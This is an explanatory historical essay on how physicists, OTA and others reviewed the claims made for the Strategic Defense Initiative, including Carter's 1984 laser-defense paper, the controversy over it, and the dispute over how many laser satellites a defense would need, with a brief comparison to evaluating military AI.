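# Independent Scientific Reviews of the Strategic Defense Initiative and Their Lessons for Evaluating Military AI

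## The Strategic Defense Initiative and how its claims could be judged

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme on defenses against nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan announced it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and opponents soon nicknamed it Star Wars. While the research went on, physicists, computer scientists and analysts working for Congress examined its supporters' claims. These were hard to judge because nobody had yet built the weapons and much of the evidence was secret.

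### From the speech to the programme

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) spoke mostly about Soviet forces and the defense budget. Near the end, he called on the scientists who had given the country nuclear weapons to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". He ordered only an effort to define a long-term research programme whose ultimate goal was to end the threat from strategic nuclear missiles. He said that the task might not be finished by the end of the century and that the United States would keep its nuclear deterrent in the meantime. He also acknowledged that a defense paired with offensive missiles could look aggressive.

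Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, trace the decision to pursue SDI to Reagan and a handful of political supporters, and report that neither defense technology specialists nor the cabinet had examined it before the announcement. Both men were critics of SDI, but York had directed Pentagon research under Eisenhower and Kennedy and knew the usual process.

The studies came afterwards. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led more than 50 scientists and engineers who looked for promising technologies and drew up a research plan. Their public summary, the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), says they finished "with a sense of optimism", but the body of the summary is more cautious. The team thought that nobody could make an informed decision about developing a system before the end of the 1980s, and it expected the hardest problems to need ten to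 twenty years of research. Many members came from weapons laboratories such as Livermore and Los Alamos, or from contractors such as Hughes Aircraft and Raytheon, all of which were candidates for the research funding. The findings could still be right, but the study was not an independent technical review in the sense of an assessment by qualified people who neither run nor profit from a programme and who control their own conclusions.

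Fred Hoffman, a defense analyst, led a smaller team of outside experts on the strategic side. In *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*, Hoffman (1983) argued that partial defenses would be worth having even if a nearly leakproof defense proved unattainable. He called this judgment tentative because there was no system design to assess.

Reagan then signed a directive, the White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative*, which made the Fletcher plan the programme's general guide, emphasized non-nuclear weapons and created a manager who would report directly to the Secretary of Defense. On 24 April 1984 the Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, chartered the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the programme. At first SDIO mostly took over existing projects. In *What Did We Get For Our $30-Billion Investment in SDI/BMD?*, former SDIO directors Abrahamson and Cooper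 (1993) count about $1.8 billion (in 1993 dollars) transferred from the armed services and other agencies in the first year. Only $50 million of this paid for new work, mainly studies of system concepts and of battle management, the computing that tracks targets, assigns weapons and directs a defense during an attack.

### What a defense has to do

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and the defender's task changes along the way. The physicist Ashton Carter calculated the times and altitudes in the table for a future Soviet missile that climbs like the American MX. He published them in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984), a background paper for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology. The tasks in the last column follow the Fletcher study.

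| Phase | Time | Altitude | The defender's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | Launch to about 170 seconds | Ground to 200 km | Detect the launch and destroy the booster while its engines burn |
| Post-boost | To about 650 seconds | 200 km to near the peak, about 1,200 km | Hit the "bus", the small vehicle that releases warheads and decoys one by one, before it has emptied |
| Midcourse | Until roughly two minutes before impact | Over the peak and down to 100 km | Tell warheads from decoys and debris, track them all, and intercept cheaply |
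| Terminal | The last two minutes or so | Below 100 km | Intercept each remaining warhead near its target |

A missile is the best target during its boost phase, but this is also when the defender has the least time to hit it. The booster is hot and bright, and it still carries all its warheads and decoys. Carter's example has ten warheads, while the Fletcher team forecast tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying one booster might leave a hundred or more fewer objects for the later layers of defense to handle. But the defender has to detect and strike the booster from space, over enemy territory, within three minutes. The attacker can also shorten that time by building boosters that burn out faster. The Soviet SS-18 of the time burned for five minutes and reached 300 to 400 kilometers. Carter cites Pentagon studies of a booster about the size of the MX that would lose a quarter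 of its payload but burn out in less than one minute, at 80 to 90 kilometers, where the atmosphere still blocks some kinds of beam.

The midcourse phase gives the defender far more time, but the defender must tell warheads from decoys. There is no air to slow light objects down, so a cheap, light decoy follows the same path as a warhead. During reentry, the air slows the light decoys and separates them from the warheads, but by then each interceptor can protect only a small area, so an attacker can overwhelm whichever sites it chooses.

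SDI researchers worked on two families of weapon for these tasks. Directed-energy weapons damage their targets with a laser or a particle beam. A laser can burn a hole in a booster or hit it with a pulse whose shock collapses the structure, while a particle beam deposits energy inside the target and ruins its internal parts. Kinetic interceptors destroy their targets by colliding with them, though Carter lists them among the "beam" weapons too. Directed-energy weapons reach their targets much faster. Light crosses 1,000 kilometers in about three thousandths of a second, while a projectile moving at 5 kilometers per second needs 200 seconds, which is longer than the entire boost phase of an MX.

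### Four questions in one

People who asked whether SDI would work could mean any of four things:

- whether a component works, for instance whether a laser reaches the required power or a sensor can follow a cold warhead against the background of space;
- whether the whole system works, with every sensor, weapon and computer acting together in its first real battle;
- whether the system survives countermeasures, meaning anything an adversary does to defeat it, such as decoys, shielding or attacks on its satellites;
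- whether having the system makes war less likely.

Components are the easiest to demonstrate. The Fletcher team proposed a series of demonstrations before 1990, including a megawatt-class laser on the ground and a fast non-nuclear interceptor. Success in any of these would have been real evidence about that component, but it would have done little to answer the other three questions.

Test and evaluation is the military's term for measuring whether a system works as required. It ranges from laboratory trials of single parts to trials in which ordinary troops use the finished system in realistic conditions. SDI could never have been tested that realistically. The largest attack the Fletcher team considered involved more than 3,000 missiles launched at once, with over 30,000 warheads, and nobody can rehearse that. The military would have had to rely on simulation instead. The team listed the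 simulation environment among the things still to develop, along with some 10 million lines of software. Computer scientists would soon dispute whether that software could be trusted.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 also limited testing. In it the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defenses. By the 1980s the treaty allowed each country one site, around its capital or a missile field, with at most 100 ground-based launchers. Lakoff and York write that the two countries agreed to this because neither had the technology for an effective defense and both saw that limits on defenses would weaken the incentive to add missiles. Research stayed legal, but the traditional reading of the treaty forbade the development and testing of space-based and other mobile systems. Reagan's officials came to argue that this ban did not cover devices based on "other physical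 principles", such as lasers. *SDI Briefing*, a January 1987 memorandum by Tobey and Steiner of the National Security Council staff, says that Reagan reserved the right to use this broader reading in October 1985 but kept the programme within the traditional one.

Without a full test, claims about the whole system rested on arithmetic. The Fletcher team imagined three layers, each missing 10 percent of what reaches it. Since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, one warhead in a thousand would arrive, or 30 out of 30,000. This calculation is valid only if problems in one layer do not make the others less effective. The team assumed this when it wrote that any given Soviet response would affect only one phase, but its own account of the boost phase suggests otherwise. If the first layer stops nothing instead of 90 percent, the midcourse layer faces ten times as many warheads and decoys as planned, and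 there is no reason to expect it to still stop 90 percent of them.

The Fletcher team called the survival of the system's parts against countermeasures a critical issue and admitted that the answer remained to be worked out. There was still no answer three years later, when the Pentagon had a plan for a first deployment of 210 satellites with ten kinetic interceptors each and up to 1,000 ground-based interceptors, at a rough price of $32 to $60 billion. According to Tobey and Steiner, when White House officials asked how the satellites would survive, the Pentagon sent a half-page reply that considered 32 Soviet anti-missile interceptors and 20 anti-satellite weapons and judged the threat limited. The Pentagon had not analyzed ballistic missiles reprogrammed to strike objects in orbit, reloads for the interceptors, or a large Soviet laser. In another internal paper, since published by the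 State Department, officials called survivability "clearly the weakest element" of the plan. These officials wanted SDI to continue, so their doubts are harder to dismiss than those of its opponents.

### A shield or a better deterrent

Whether a defense is good enough depends on what it is for, and the public and official ideas of SDI's purpose differed. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* said that Reagan wanted America to "forsake" deterrence by threat of retaliation. Lakoff and York note that Reagan repeatedly said he meant to protect people and not just missile launchers. But the aim in his 1984 directive was to show the feasibility of "enhancing deterrence". A supporter of missile defense complained in the Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* that this had "diluted" the original goal.

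Hoffman's figures show how much the choice of goal matters. He took four layers that each stop only half of what reaches them. About 6 percent of an attack gets through, because 0.5⁴ is one sixteenth, so some 300 of 5,000 warheads arrive. If they fall on cities, the defense has failed completely. But an attacker who must be sure of destroying particular military targets cannot know which warheads will get through. Hoffman estimated that he must aim at least 30 at every target, and two or three times as many for high confidence. With 5,000 warheads, he could cover about 165 targets at 30 each, or about 80 at 60 each. A planner who needed to destroy several hundred would have to give up the idea. Proof that SDI would leak would therefore refute the claim that it could shield cities, but not Hoffman's argument.

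Former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger took much the same position. In a newspaper column, *Soviets May Plan a December Surprise*, Kissinger (1984) conceded that a perfect defense of the population was "almost certainly unattainable". He still favored research, because an attacker who knew that half of his opponent's land-based missiles would survive had much less reason to strike.

Reagan never quite chose between protecting American missiles and ending reliance on nuclear retaliation. In a secret directive of May 1985, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (White House, 1985), he told officials to say that retaliation would remain the key to deterrence for the foreseeable future. He also told them that the research could not aim simply at protecting American missiles. From then on, the national security adviser had to clear every official statement about SDI in advance, including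 statements in scientific channels. Because of this requirement, consistent statements by officials after that date are weak evidence that they actually agreed.

### Stability and the Nitze criteria

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. A defense can undermine it. Suppose two countries each have 5,000 warheads and a defense that can stop 1,000. The defense hardly matters against a full attack, since 4,000 warheads get through. But if one country strikes first and destroys four fifths of its rival's warheads, its defense can stop the 1,000 that remain. Both governments therefore have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Hoffman similarly warned that a defense that works well up to some size of attack and then fails quickly could reduce stability if the missiles behind it are vulnerable.

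Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, turned such worries into conditions in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech describes a long transition from offensive to defensive weapons, with the eventual abolition of nuclear arms. His conditions became known as the Nitze criteria and appear in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. A defense had to be effective, survive attack, and be "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition means that the extra defense needed to stop one more warhead must cost less than that warhead costs the attacker. Hoffman had listed similar requirements sixteen months earlier.

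Reagan's May 1985 directive set survivability and marginal cost as conditions and linked each to a danger. A fragile defense gives an adversary a reason to attack it first in a crisis, and a defense that costs more to extend than to overwhelm gives an adversary a reason to build more missiles. The fourth question, about war, is mostly a matter of political judgment, but part of it depends on survivability and marginal cost, which engineers and cost analysts can estimate.

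Some of SDI's strongest supporters hated the criteria. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defense, said that they "were put in to kill" the programme. General William Burns, who had served under Nitze, answered that they would kill only an early, imprudent deployment. Weinberger disliked the cost condition because the first satellites and sensors carry large fixed costs, which are hard to account for when comparing the cost of one interceptor with that of one warhead. Tobey and Steiner thought he had a limited but legitimate point. They were much more critical of the directive that his department drafted in January 1987, which would have required instead that a deployment be an integral part of the complete future system. Planners could have met that standard for almost any first phase by describing a second phase to follow it.

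Military AI raises the same four questions. A program may recognize tanks in test photographs, but the unit that relies on it may still fail when a data link drops or tired operators stop checking its answers. An enemy can also disguise the tanks. Even a system that copes with all of this could make a nuclear-armed rival fear for its own missiles and be more willing to use them early.

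## The 1984 Office of Technology Assessment paper on beam weapons

Congress had its own source of technical advice on SDI, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress created OTA mainly to get technical advice from outside the executive branch. In April 1984 OTA published Ashton Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, in which he judged a near-perfect defense too remote a prospect to guide policy. Six weeks later the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper.

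### How OTA worked

*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) describes the agency's procedures in detail. Warner, a consultant writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, wanted Congress to control OTA much more tightly, so he had no reason to flatter it.

Twelve members of Congress sat on OTA's governing board, six from each chamber and six from each party. Congress appointed a director for a six-year term, who attended board meetings but could not vote. John Gibbons had been director since 1979 and had about 145 permanent staff. Despite the even split between the parties, some people suspected OTA of bias. Reppert (1988), in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, recalls that some conservatives had seen the young agency as a "shadow brain trust" for Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat. According to Warner, critics on the left called it a rubber stamp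 for the White House.

OTA's main product was the full assessment, which took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average. The board had to approve the project. The staff then recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people with varied backgrounds and interests, who usually met three times to criticize the work. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might also comment. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, but it had to send the director and the board a memo listing the main ones and OTA's replies. The board also had to approve the report before release. In practice the board was not very demanding. Its meetings lasted less than an hour on average, and it usually approved new projects by acclamation because aides had settled any disagreements beforehand.

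A background paper didn't require most of these steps. OTA wrote background papers to support a larger assessment or to explore whether a subject deserved one. Any member of Congress could ask for one, and OTA could publish it without the board's approval. The director could also spend up to $30,000 studying an issue without asking the board.

### How Carter came to write the paper

In the spring of 1983, OTA expected Congress to request an assessment of missile defense soon, and it hired Carter to do preparatory work. He was a former OTA employee and a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with an Oxford doctorate in theoretical physics, according to Wikipedia's *Ash Carter*. He was Secretary of Defense by June 2015, when the Washington Post published *Pentagon chief issues new marching orders for ‘Yoda’ office* (2015).

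When Carter was about half finished, two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Republican Larry Pressler and the Democrat Paul Tsongas, asked OTA to publish his findings before the committee's hearings in April 1984. In March, the House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee requested a full assessment. The CIA's *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984), a file the agency has since released, contains their letters. The House committee urged OTA to work closely with members of the Fletcher team, which had drawn up the SDI research plan. The Senate committee mentioned that a background paper on missile defense would soon appear. On 22 March the board approved the full assessment, with Carter's paper as one of its starting points.

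### Arguing from general physics

Carter had full access to classified information and to studies done for the executive branch. His security clearance covered the designs of particular nuclear weapons, and he spent three days at the Livermore weapons laboratory in October 1983. His paper was unclassified, but he maintained that it gave a fully adequate picture. He said the important features of the proposed weapons followed from well-known physics, much of which specialists had discussed for 20 years, and the designs were still so vague that secret details made no difference to the argument.

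In earlier disputes over missile defense, analysts could study a system that engineers were already developing. SDI had no such system, so Carter took each type of weapon, estimated roughly what it would need to do against a Soviet attack, and asked how the Soviet Union could respond. He warned readers not to attach significance to the precise numbers.

This approach can yield firm conclusions even about a secret device. Livermore was working on a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to produce a beam of X-rays, and its wavelength and expected power were secret. Carter assumed a round figure for the wavelength and calculated the best performance any such laser could achieve. If even a perfect laser would have trouble destroying boosters, the real one would too, whatever its classified performance.

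He could be more definite about High Frontier, the plan promoted by Daniel Graham, because Graham's group had published figures. They proposed satellites at an altitude of 600 kilometers that would fire interceptors at 1 kilometer per second. A missile with the boost profile of the American MX burns out at 200 kilometers after three minutes. An interceptor fired straight down would need 400 seconds to reach that height, so it could never catch the missile in its boost phase. It had a small chance against the slower Soviet SS-18, but in the group's example the interceptor left its satellite 53 seconds before the Soviet missile took off, with no explanation of how the defender would know when to fire.

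### The laser calculation

Carter's main example was a laser in orbit that gets its energy from the reaction of hydrogen with fluorine. Even a perfect laser beam spreads as it travels, because light diffracts. A larger mirror or a shorter wavelength makes it spread less. Brightness measures how much power the laser puts into a given cone of directions, and for an ideal laser it is

B = P × A / λ²

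where P is the power, A the area of the mirror and λ the wavelength. At a distance R, each square meter at the center of the beam receives B / R² watts. If a booster fails after absorbing an energy H on each square meter, which is its hardness, the laser has to stay on it for a dwell time of

t = H × R² / B

Carter assumed a power of 20 megawatts, a mirror 10 meters across (78.5 square meters) and a wavelength of 2.7 millionths of a meter. This gives a brightness of about 2.16 × 10²⁰ watts per steradian, the unit of solid angle. For hardness he took 10 kilojoules per square centimeter, or 10⁸ joules per square meter, which he thought a solid-fueled booster could withstand with a little care in its design. At 4,000 kilometers the dwell time is then

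t = 10⁸ × (4 × 10⁶)² / (2.16 × 10²⁰) ≈ 7.4 seconds

Carter's own figure was 6.6 seconds. He assumed the power was spread evenly over a spot 1.3 meters wide, which is slightly more concentrated than an ideal beam can be. The difference of about 12 percent hardly matters because he considered estimates of the hardness of future boosters reliable only within a factor of two or three. For existing Soviet boosters, he put the uncertainty at a factor of ten, and some of them might fail at 1 kilojoule per square centimeter or less.

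Halving the distance cuts the dwell time to a quarter, so Carter's laser needs 1.7 seconds at 2,000 kilometers, which he used as an average. He also assumed that the laser would start firing 30 seconds after launch, once the defender had confirmed the attack and the boosters had climbed high enough for the beam to reach them. That leaves 150 seconds of an MX-like boost phase, enough for about 90 boosters if the beam can switch targets instantly. The Soviet Union had 1,400 boosters and could launch them together. Since most satellites would be over other parts of the world, Carter estimated that the whole fleet would need about 160. Estimates of this kind soon became a separate dispute.

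A Soviet designer could change either term of the calculation by making the booster more resistant to the laser or by shortening its burn time. The table shows how many boosters one laser could then destroy at an average distance of 2,000 kilometers.

| Soviet booster | Hardness (kJ/cm²) | Dwell time | Time available | Boosters destroyed per laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the MX | 10 | 1.7 s | 150 s | About 90 |
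| Shielded and spinning | 60 | 10 s | 150 s | 15 |
| Fast-burning | 10 | 1.7 s | 20 to 40 s | 12 to 24 |
| Fast-burning, shielded and spinning | 60 | 10 s | 20 to 40 s | 2 to 4 |

The shield is a coating that burns off and carries the heat away. One gram on each square centimeter would probably triple the booster's hardness. Spinning the booster would triple it again, because any one spot would face the laser only a third of the time. Together the two measures could increase hardness ninefold, but Carter used a sixfold increase in his example. On an MX, the coating would weigh more than 1,000 kilograms, and the designer would have to remove several of the ten warheads.

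Fast-burning boosters worried Carter more. He called them a potent and perhaps decisive countermeasure against almost every kind of boost-phase weapon. He slightly overstated their effect on the laser when he wrote that they would require five to ten times as many satellites. He got that figure by comparing their 20 to 40 seconds with 200 seconds for an ordinary booster, but he had earlier allowed only 150. With 150 seconds the factor is about four to eight, which is still very bad for the defender.

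An improved laser, with 80 megawatts of power and a mirror 50 meters across, would be 100 times brighter and could destroy even a shielded booster at 2,000 kilometers in a tenth of a second. Carter saw no fundamental obstacle to building a laser that bright. But it would be about 10 million times brighter than the one on the Air Force's Airborne Laser Laboratory, and the chemical laser that the Pentagon was then developing would produce only a few megawatts, on the ground. Carter also estimated that destroying 1,000 boosters would take 300,000 kilograms of chemical fuel above the Soviet missile fields. Since the satellites would not stay above the fields, the defender would need about 10 million kilograms in orbit, or some 670 space shuttle loads.

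The attacker could also go after the lasers. Carter illustrated this with a parable. The United States puts its lasers in orbit at 1,000 kilometers and forbids foreign spacecraft to come within 100 kilometers of them, which protects them from nuclear mines. The Soviet Union then places similar lasers just outside the forbidden zone, where they can fire on the American lasers seconds before a missile attack. The United States now has to keep Soviet spacecraft thousands of kilometers away, which amounts to controlling all of near-earth space. Even if it manages that, the Soviet Union can still launch X-ray lasers from the ground at the last moment and open a hole in the defense. The X-ray lasers need not be very good, because a satellite is easier to destroy than a booster.

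### Why a near-perfect defense looked so remote

Carter complained that SDI had no clear goal to measure it against. Weinberger had said in March 1983 that the aim was a defense that was "thoroughly reliable and total". Later the Pentagon's general counsel, William Taft, wrote to Congress that the aim was to deter war, not to save lives once a war had begun.

For the sake of argument, Carter defined a near-perfect defense as one that lets through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. This definition was generous, because by his account 5 megatons over the ten largest American cities could kill several million people.

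The paper's most important argument against trying to defend every city applies whether or not the defense uses lasers. If ten warheads attack ten missile silos, one for each, a defender who only wants to save one silo can choose it at the last moment and needs one interceptor, assuming the interceptor works perfectly. A defender who must save all of ten cities needs 100, because the attacker can send all ten warheads to any one city, so each city needs ten interceptors. If the attacker doubles his force, the defender of the silos needs one more interceptor and the defender of the cities needs another 100.

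Carter also applied this to a whole country, assuming 14,000 Soviet warheads and two layers of defense that each stop 90 percent. Only 140 warheads would reach the final layer, along with 140 decoys. But a ground-based interceptor could protect only the area within about 50 kilometers, so the country would need more than 1,000 sites. Because the attacker could aim all 280 warheads and decoys at any one site, full protection would take 280,000 interceptors.

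He added three more reasons. Every proposed defense already had a known countermeasure, and in general the Soviet Union could build the countermeasure with existing technology while the United States could not yet build the defense. Soviet planners could stop aiming at military targets and concentrate on cities. Missile defenses also would not stop bombers, cruise missiles or a bomb in a packing crate.

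Supporters of SDI answered that experts had been wrong before. Weinberger liked to recall that Truman's chief of staff had said the atomic bomb would never go off, and that Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, had dismissed the intercontinental missile. Carter thought missile defense was vitally different from the atomic bomb or the moon landings because it had to beat "a hostile intelligence bent on sabotaging the enterprise", whereas the laws of nature do not change in response to what engineers do. He judged the prospect of a near-perfect defense so remote that it should not be "the basis of public expectation or national policy", though he did not claim to have proved it impossible. He wrote that informed defense specialists seemed to agree, but offered no survey of them.

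### Partial defenses and their side effects

Carter did not reject less ambitious defenses. He listed possible uses for them, including protecting American missiles in their silos, intercepting missiles launched by accident, and discouraging small nuclear strikes on military targets. Older kinds of ground-based interceptor might be enough for such modest goals, with less technical risk than beam weapons.

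He thought the value of some of these uses depended on opinions about nuclear war that no engineer could settle. For example, if NATO were losing a war in Europe, it might be tempted to cut the Soviet army's supplies by hitting ten railway lines with ten nuclear weapons. Some strategists wanted defenses on both sides to remove that temptation. Critics replied that the defense might only lead NATO to fire ten weapons at each line, since a government that had already decided to use ten nuclear weapons might not shrink from using 100.

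Any benefit also had to outweigh the side effects, of which Carter described eight:

- A defense helps the side that strikes first more than its victim.
- The Soviet Union would probably build a defense too, which would blunt American missiles.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would end, and the rest of arms control might suffer with it.
- Soviet defenses could largely disarm Britain, France and China, whose missiles most analysts thought were good for American security.
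- The United States would want other new programmes to go with the defense, from decoys for its own missiles to civil defense shelters.
- The money would come out of other budgets, and once both countries had defenses it would be very hard to return to a ban.
- Negotiators would have to decide how many missiles a defensive satellite was worth.
- Each side would probably overrate the other's defense, since only the owner knows its hidden flaws.

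The effect on first strikes is the most direct threat to stability, but Carter did not think it settled whether defenses would reduce stability overall. A defense that could save most of a country's missiles from a surprise attack would make the attack less attractive.

### The dispute

Pressler released the paper on 24 April 1984. The next day Gibbons read long passages from it to the Foreign Relations Committee and appeared to agree with them. The preface identified it as a background paper, not a full assessment, and Carter took sole responsibility for errors of fact or judgment. Many people nevertheless treated it as OTA's official verdict. Warner's examples include the astronomer Carl Sagan. On 16 May the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak attacked OTA in the Washington Post.

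On 4 June Taft, now Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper because of its "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The Fletcher team, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the scientists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz had criticized it on technical grounds or were about to. The Fletcher team was defending its own research plan, and Los Alamos stood to receive some of the plan's funding.

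Other critics said Carter had leaked secrets. A Livermore scientist wrote to Senator Ted Stevens, the vice-chairman of OTA's board, that Carter had revealed ideas that had never been published openly, and called his behavior "at best unethical". The Energy Department worried about what he had written on the X-ray laser. Senator James McClure asked the FBI to investigate, but the FBI would not act without a request from the board or one of the agencies involved. According to Warner, the Pentagon was reluctant to make one because it would have had to identify the secret passages in public and admit that its own offices had been careless. Senator Orrin Hatch, a board member, then took the matter to the Senate Ethics Committee.

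The charge had some force because OTA had never obtained a formal clearance. In March Carter and Peter Sharfman, who managed OTA's work on international security, had given a draft to a senior official in the Army's missile-defense office and asked whether it was accurate and contained anything sensitive. On 10 April the official told them that some of it was sensitive and belonged to the Energy Department and the Pentagon's SDI office. Warner writes that they never asked the SDI office for clearance and apparently never consulted the Energy Department. The SDI office was barely functioning at the time, since Weinberger signed its charter on the day the paper came out, but they could have consulted the Energy Department. A Pentagon inquiry later found that nobody in the Defense Department had been "deliberately culpable".

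Critics also objected to the choice of author. Carter had links with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, and had co-chaired a forum on space defense for the group in April 1984. OTA's Advisory Council, made up mostly of outside experts, advised the director and the board. One member thought OTA should have taken more care with such a controversial subject. The council later told Gibbons that it was unhappy with the paper and that he should not publish another like it.

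Finally, the board had neither paid for nor approved the paper. OTA had spent $29,700 on it, $300 less than the amount that would have required Gibbons to get the board's consent. Board members received their copies on 23 April, one day before publication instead of the usual three or more.

### OTA's answer, and what the complaints amounted to

Gibbons did not withdraw the paper. He asked three outside experts to read both the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms of it: Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Under Secretary of Defense. In telephone interviews, all three praised the paper and advised him to keep it in print. He reported this to the board on 13 July.

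Warner dismissed the three as opponents of strategic defense. They were qualified, and Townes had led two Pentagon studies of how to base the MX missile. But they also had ties to the paper or to OTA. Carter had thanked Kent for his help and had quoted Townes calling a perfect defense "quite impractical". Perry became chairman of OTA's Advisory Council in the same period, according to an OTA annual report. Their support shows that senior defense experts found the paper respectable, but written reviews by people without such ties would have been more convincing.

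Most of the complaints concerned procedure, and some were fair. Carter and Sharfman should have followed up the Army's warning. Gibbons made a background paper look more like an official finding when he read it to the committee as testimony. The complaints about money and approval were weaker. The $29,700 price does look like an attempt to stay under the limit, but OTA's rules allowed it and did not require the board to approve a background paper. OTA had not hidden the project either, since the Foreign Relations Committee knew in March that a paper was coming. The charge of leaking secrets was more serious, but nobody tested it in public.

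None of this bears on whether Carter's physics was right. Warner lists the technical critics and calls their criticisms exhaustive, but he does not describe any error they found. The laser arithmetic is sound apart from small slips that do not affect the argument. Its inputs were more uncertain, especially the hardness of the boosters and the brightness that engineers might achieve. Carter wrote that experts mostly agreed on the facts and calculations behind the countermeasures. They disagreed about whether an apparently fatal flaw should end a project so early, or whether someone might still find a way around it. A supporter of SDI could therefore accept all of Carter's numbers and still want the research to continue.

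The dispute led OTA to begin drafting a standard clearance procedure with the Pentagon. The CIA gave OTA staff secret briefings for the full assessment in August and September 1984, but then refused them some publications. In a memo of 6 December, part of the CIA's *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications* (1984), a liaison officer set out three options: repeat the refusal on grounds of "tightened security", hand over some or all of the publications, or wait and see whether Sharfman kept pressing after another briefing. The officer assumed that OTA staff had been allowed to read such material in 1980. The memo does not mention Carter's paper, but the Evans and Novak column is in the same file.

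The Office of Technology Assessment's full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), went through all the steps that Carter's paper had skipped. Its 21-member advisory panel included both Carter and Seitz, as well as executives from Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell. OTA was also more cautious in its conclusions, saying it wanted to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. It was still fairly direct on the point that had caused so much trouble, stating that protecting the population against a determined Soviet effort did not appear to be a goal of the SDI programme.

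## The dispute over how many laser satellites a defense would need

Carter's figure of about 160 laser satellites was one of several estimates that physicists published in 1984. The estimates ranged from 45 to 2,400, although all assumed roughly the same laser. The highest, which was wrong, came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed SDI.

### The estimate and its corrections

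The group released its study in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper appeared. The physicists Kurt Gottfried of Cornell and Henry Kendall of MIT led the panel. Its members included Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, and Richard Garwin of IBM, who had advised both the White House and the Pentagon. They had no stake in the programme and controlled their own conclusions, but they thought that missile defenses would make nuclear war more likely.

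According to excerpts in The New York Review of Books, the panel assumed that the lasers would find their targets instantly and never miss, that the software would make no errors, and that the Soviet Union would add no missiles and take no countermeasures. Even then, the panel wrote, chemical-laser stations would "have to number in the thousands" (the exact figure was 2,400), and launching them would cost more than $70 billion.

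Robert Jastrow, the founder of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, attacked this number in the magazine Commentary in December 1984. He had checked it with a map of the northern hemisphere and a piece of celluloid, which he pinned at the North Pole and turned to imitate the earth's rotation. He found that about 50 orbits with four satellites in each seemed to be enough. His article and the replies to it are in a White House staff file, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025).

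By the time Jastrow wrote, the panel had lowered its estimate twice. It had originally assumed that all the Soviet missiles were at a single point, when they were spread along an arc of some 5,000 miles. Correcting this lowered the estimate to 800 satellites. The panel had also overlooked that a satellite close to its targets destroys them faster than a distant one, and correcting that lowered the estimate to 300.

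| Estimate | Satellites |
|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists, March 1984 | 2,400 |
| The same panel, in testimony to Congress | 800 |
| The same panel, in its book *The Fallacy of Star Wars* | 300 |
| Carter, April 1984 | About 160 |
| Jastrow, with map and celluloid | 200 |
| Livermore laboratory | 90, or perhaps 45 in low orbits |
| Garwin, December 1984 | 162 |

The original estimate was therefore too high by a factor of eight by the panel's reckoning, and by a factor of about 25 by Jastrow's. After the panel corrected it, the main estimates ranged from 90 to 300 satellites. Jastrow wrote that when theoretical physicists argue, "a factor of two hardly counts" and a factor of three matters a bit.

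### Why most satellites are out of range

A satellite in low orbit circles the earth about every hour and a half while the earth turns beneath it, so it cannot stay over a missile field. To always have some lasers within reach of the Soviet Union, a defender must spread satellites all the way around their orbits, and most of the lasers will be over oceans or other countries when an attack begins.

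If satellites are evenly spread over a sphere of radius r, and each can reach a distance R, the fraction that can reach any one point is about R²/4r². For satellites about 7,000 kilometers from the center of the earth with a reach of 4,000 kilometers, that is about 8 percent, or one in twelve. Halving the reach cuts the fraction to 2 percent. Tilting the orbits helps, because the satellites then spend more time at Soviet latitudes. Carter's figures imply that about one in ten would be in range.

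The absentee ratio is the number of satellites in orbit for each one in range. It depends on the size of the launch area as well as on the weapon. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), an analysis of current American plans for interceptors in orbit, explains that more of a constellation's satellites are in range of a large launch area than of a small one. The panel therefore introduced a serious error when it treated the launch area as a single point, because a satellite too far from one Soviet missile field might be close to another.

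The number of lasers needed also depends on when the missiles launch. All the estimates assumed the worst case, in which every missile launches at once and the lasers have a single boost phase to destroy them. If half the missiles launched ten minutes after the other half, the same lasers could fire at both groups, and the defender would need only about half as many.

The last factor is retargeting time, the time a laser takes to swing from one booster to the next and settle on it. Carter assumed this was zero when he calculated that each laser could destroy about 90 boosters. If the laser also needs 3 seconds to change targets, each booster takes 4.7 seconds instead of 1.7, and each laser can destroy only 32. The defense would then need about 440 satellites instead of Carter's 160. With a retargeting time of a tenth of a second, it would need only about 170.

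### Proportion or square root

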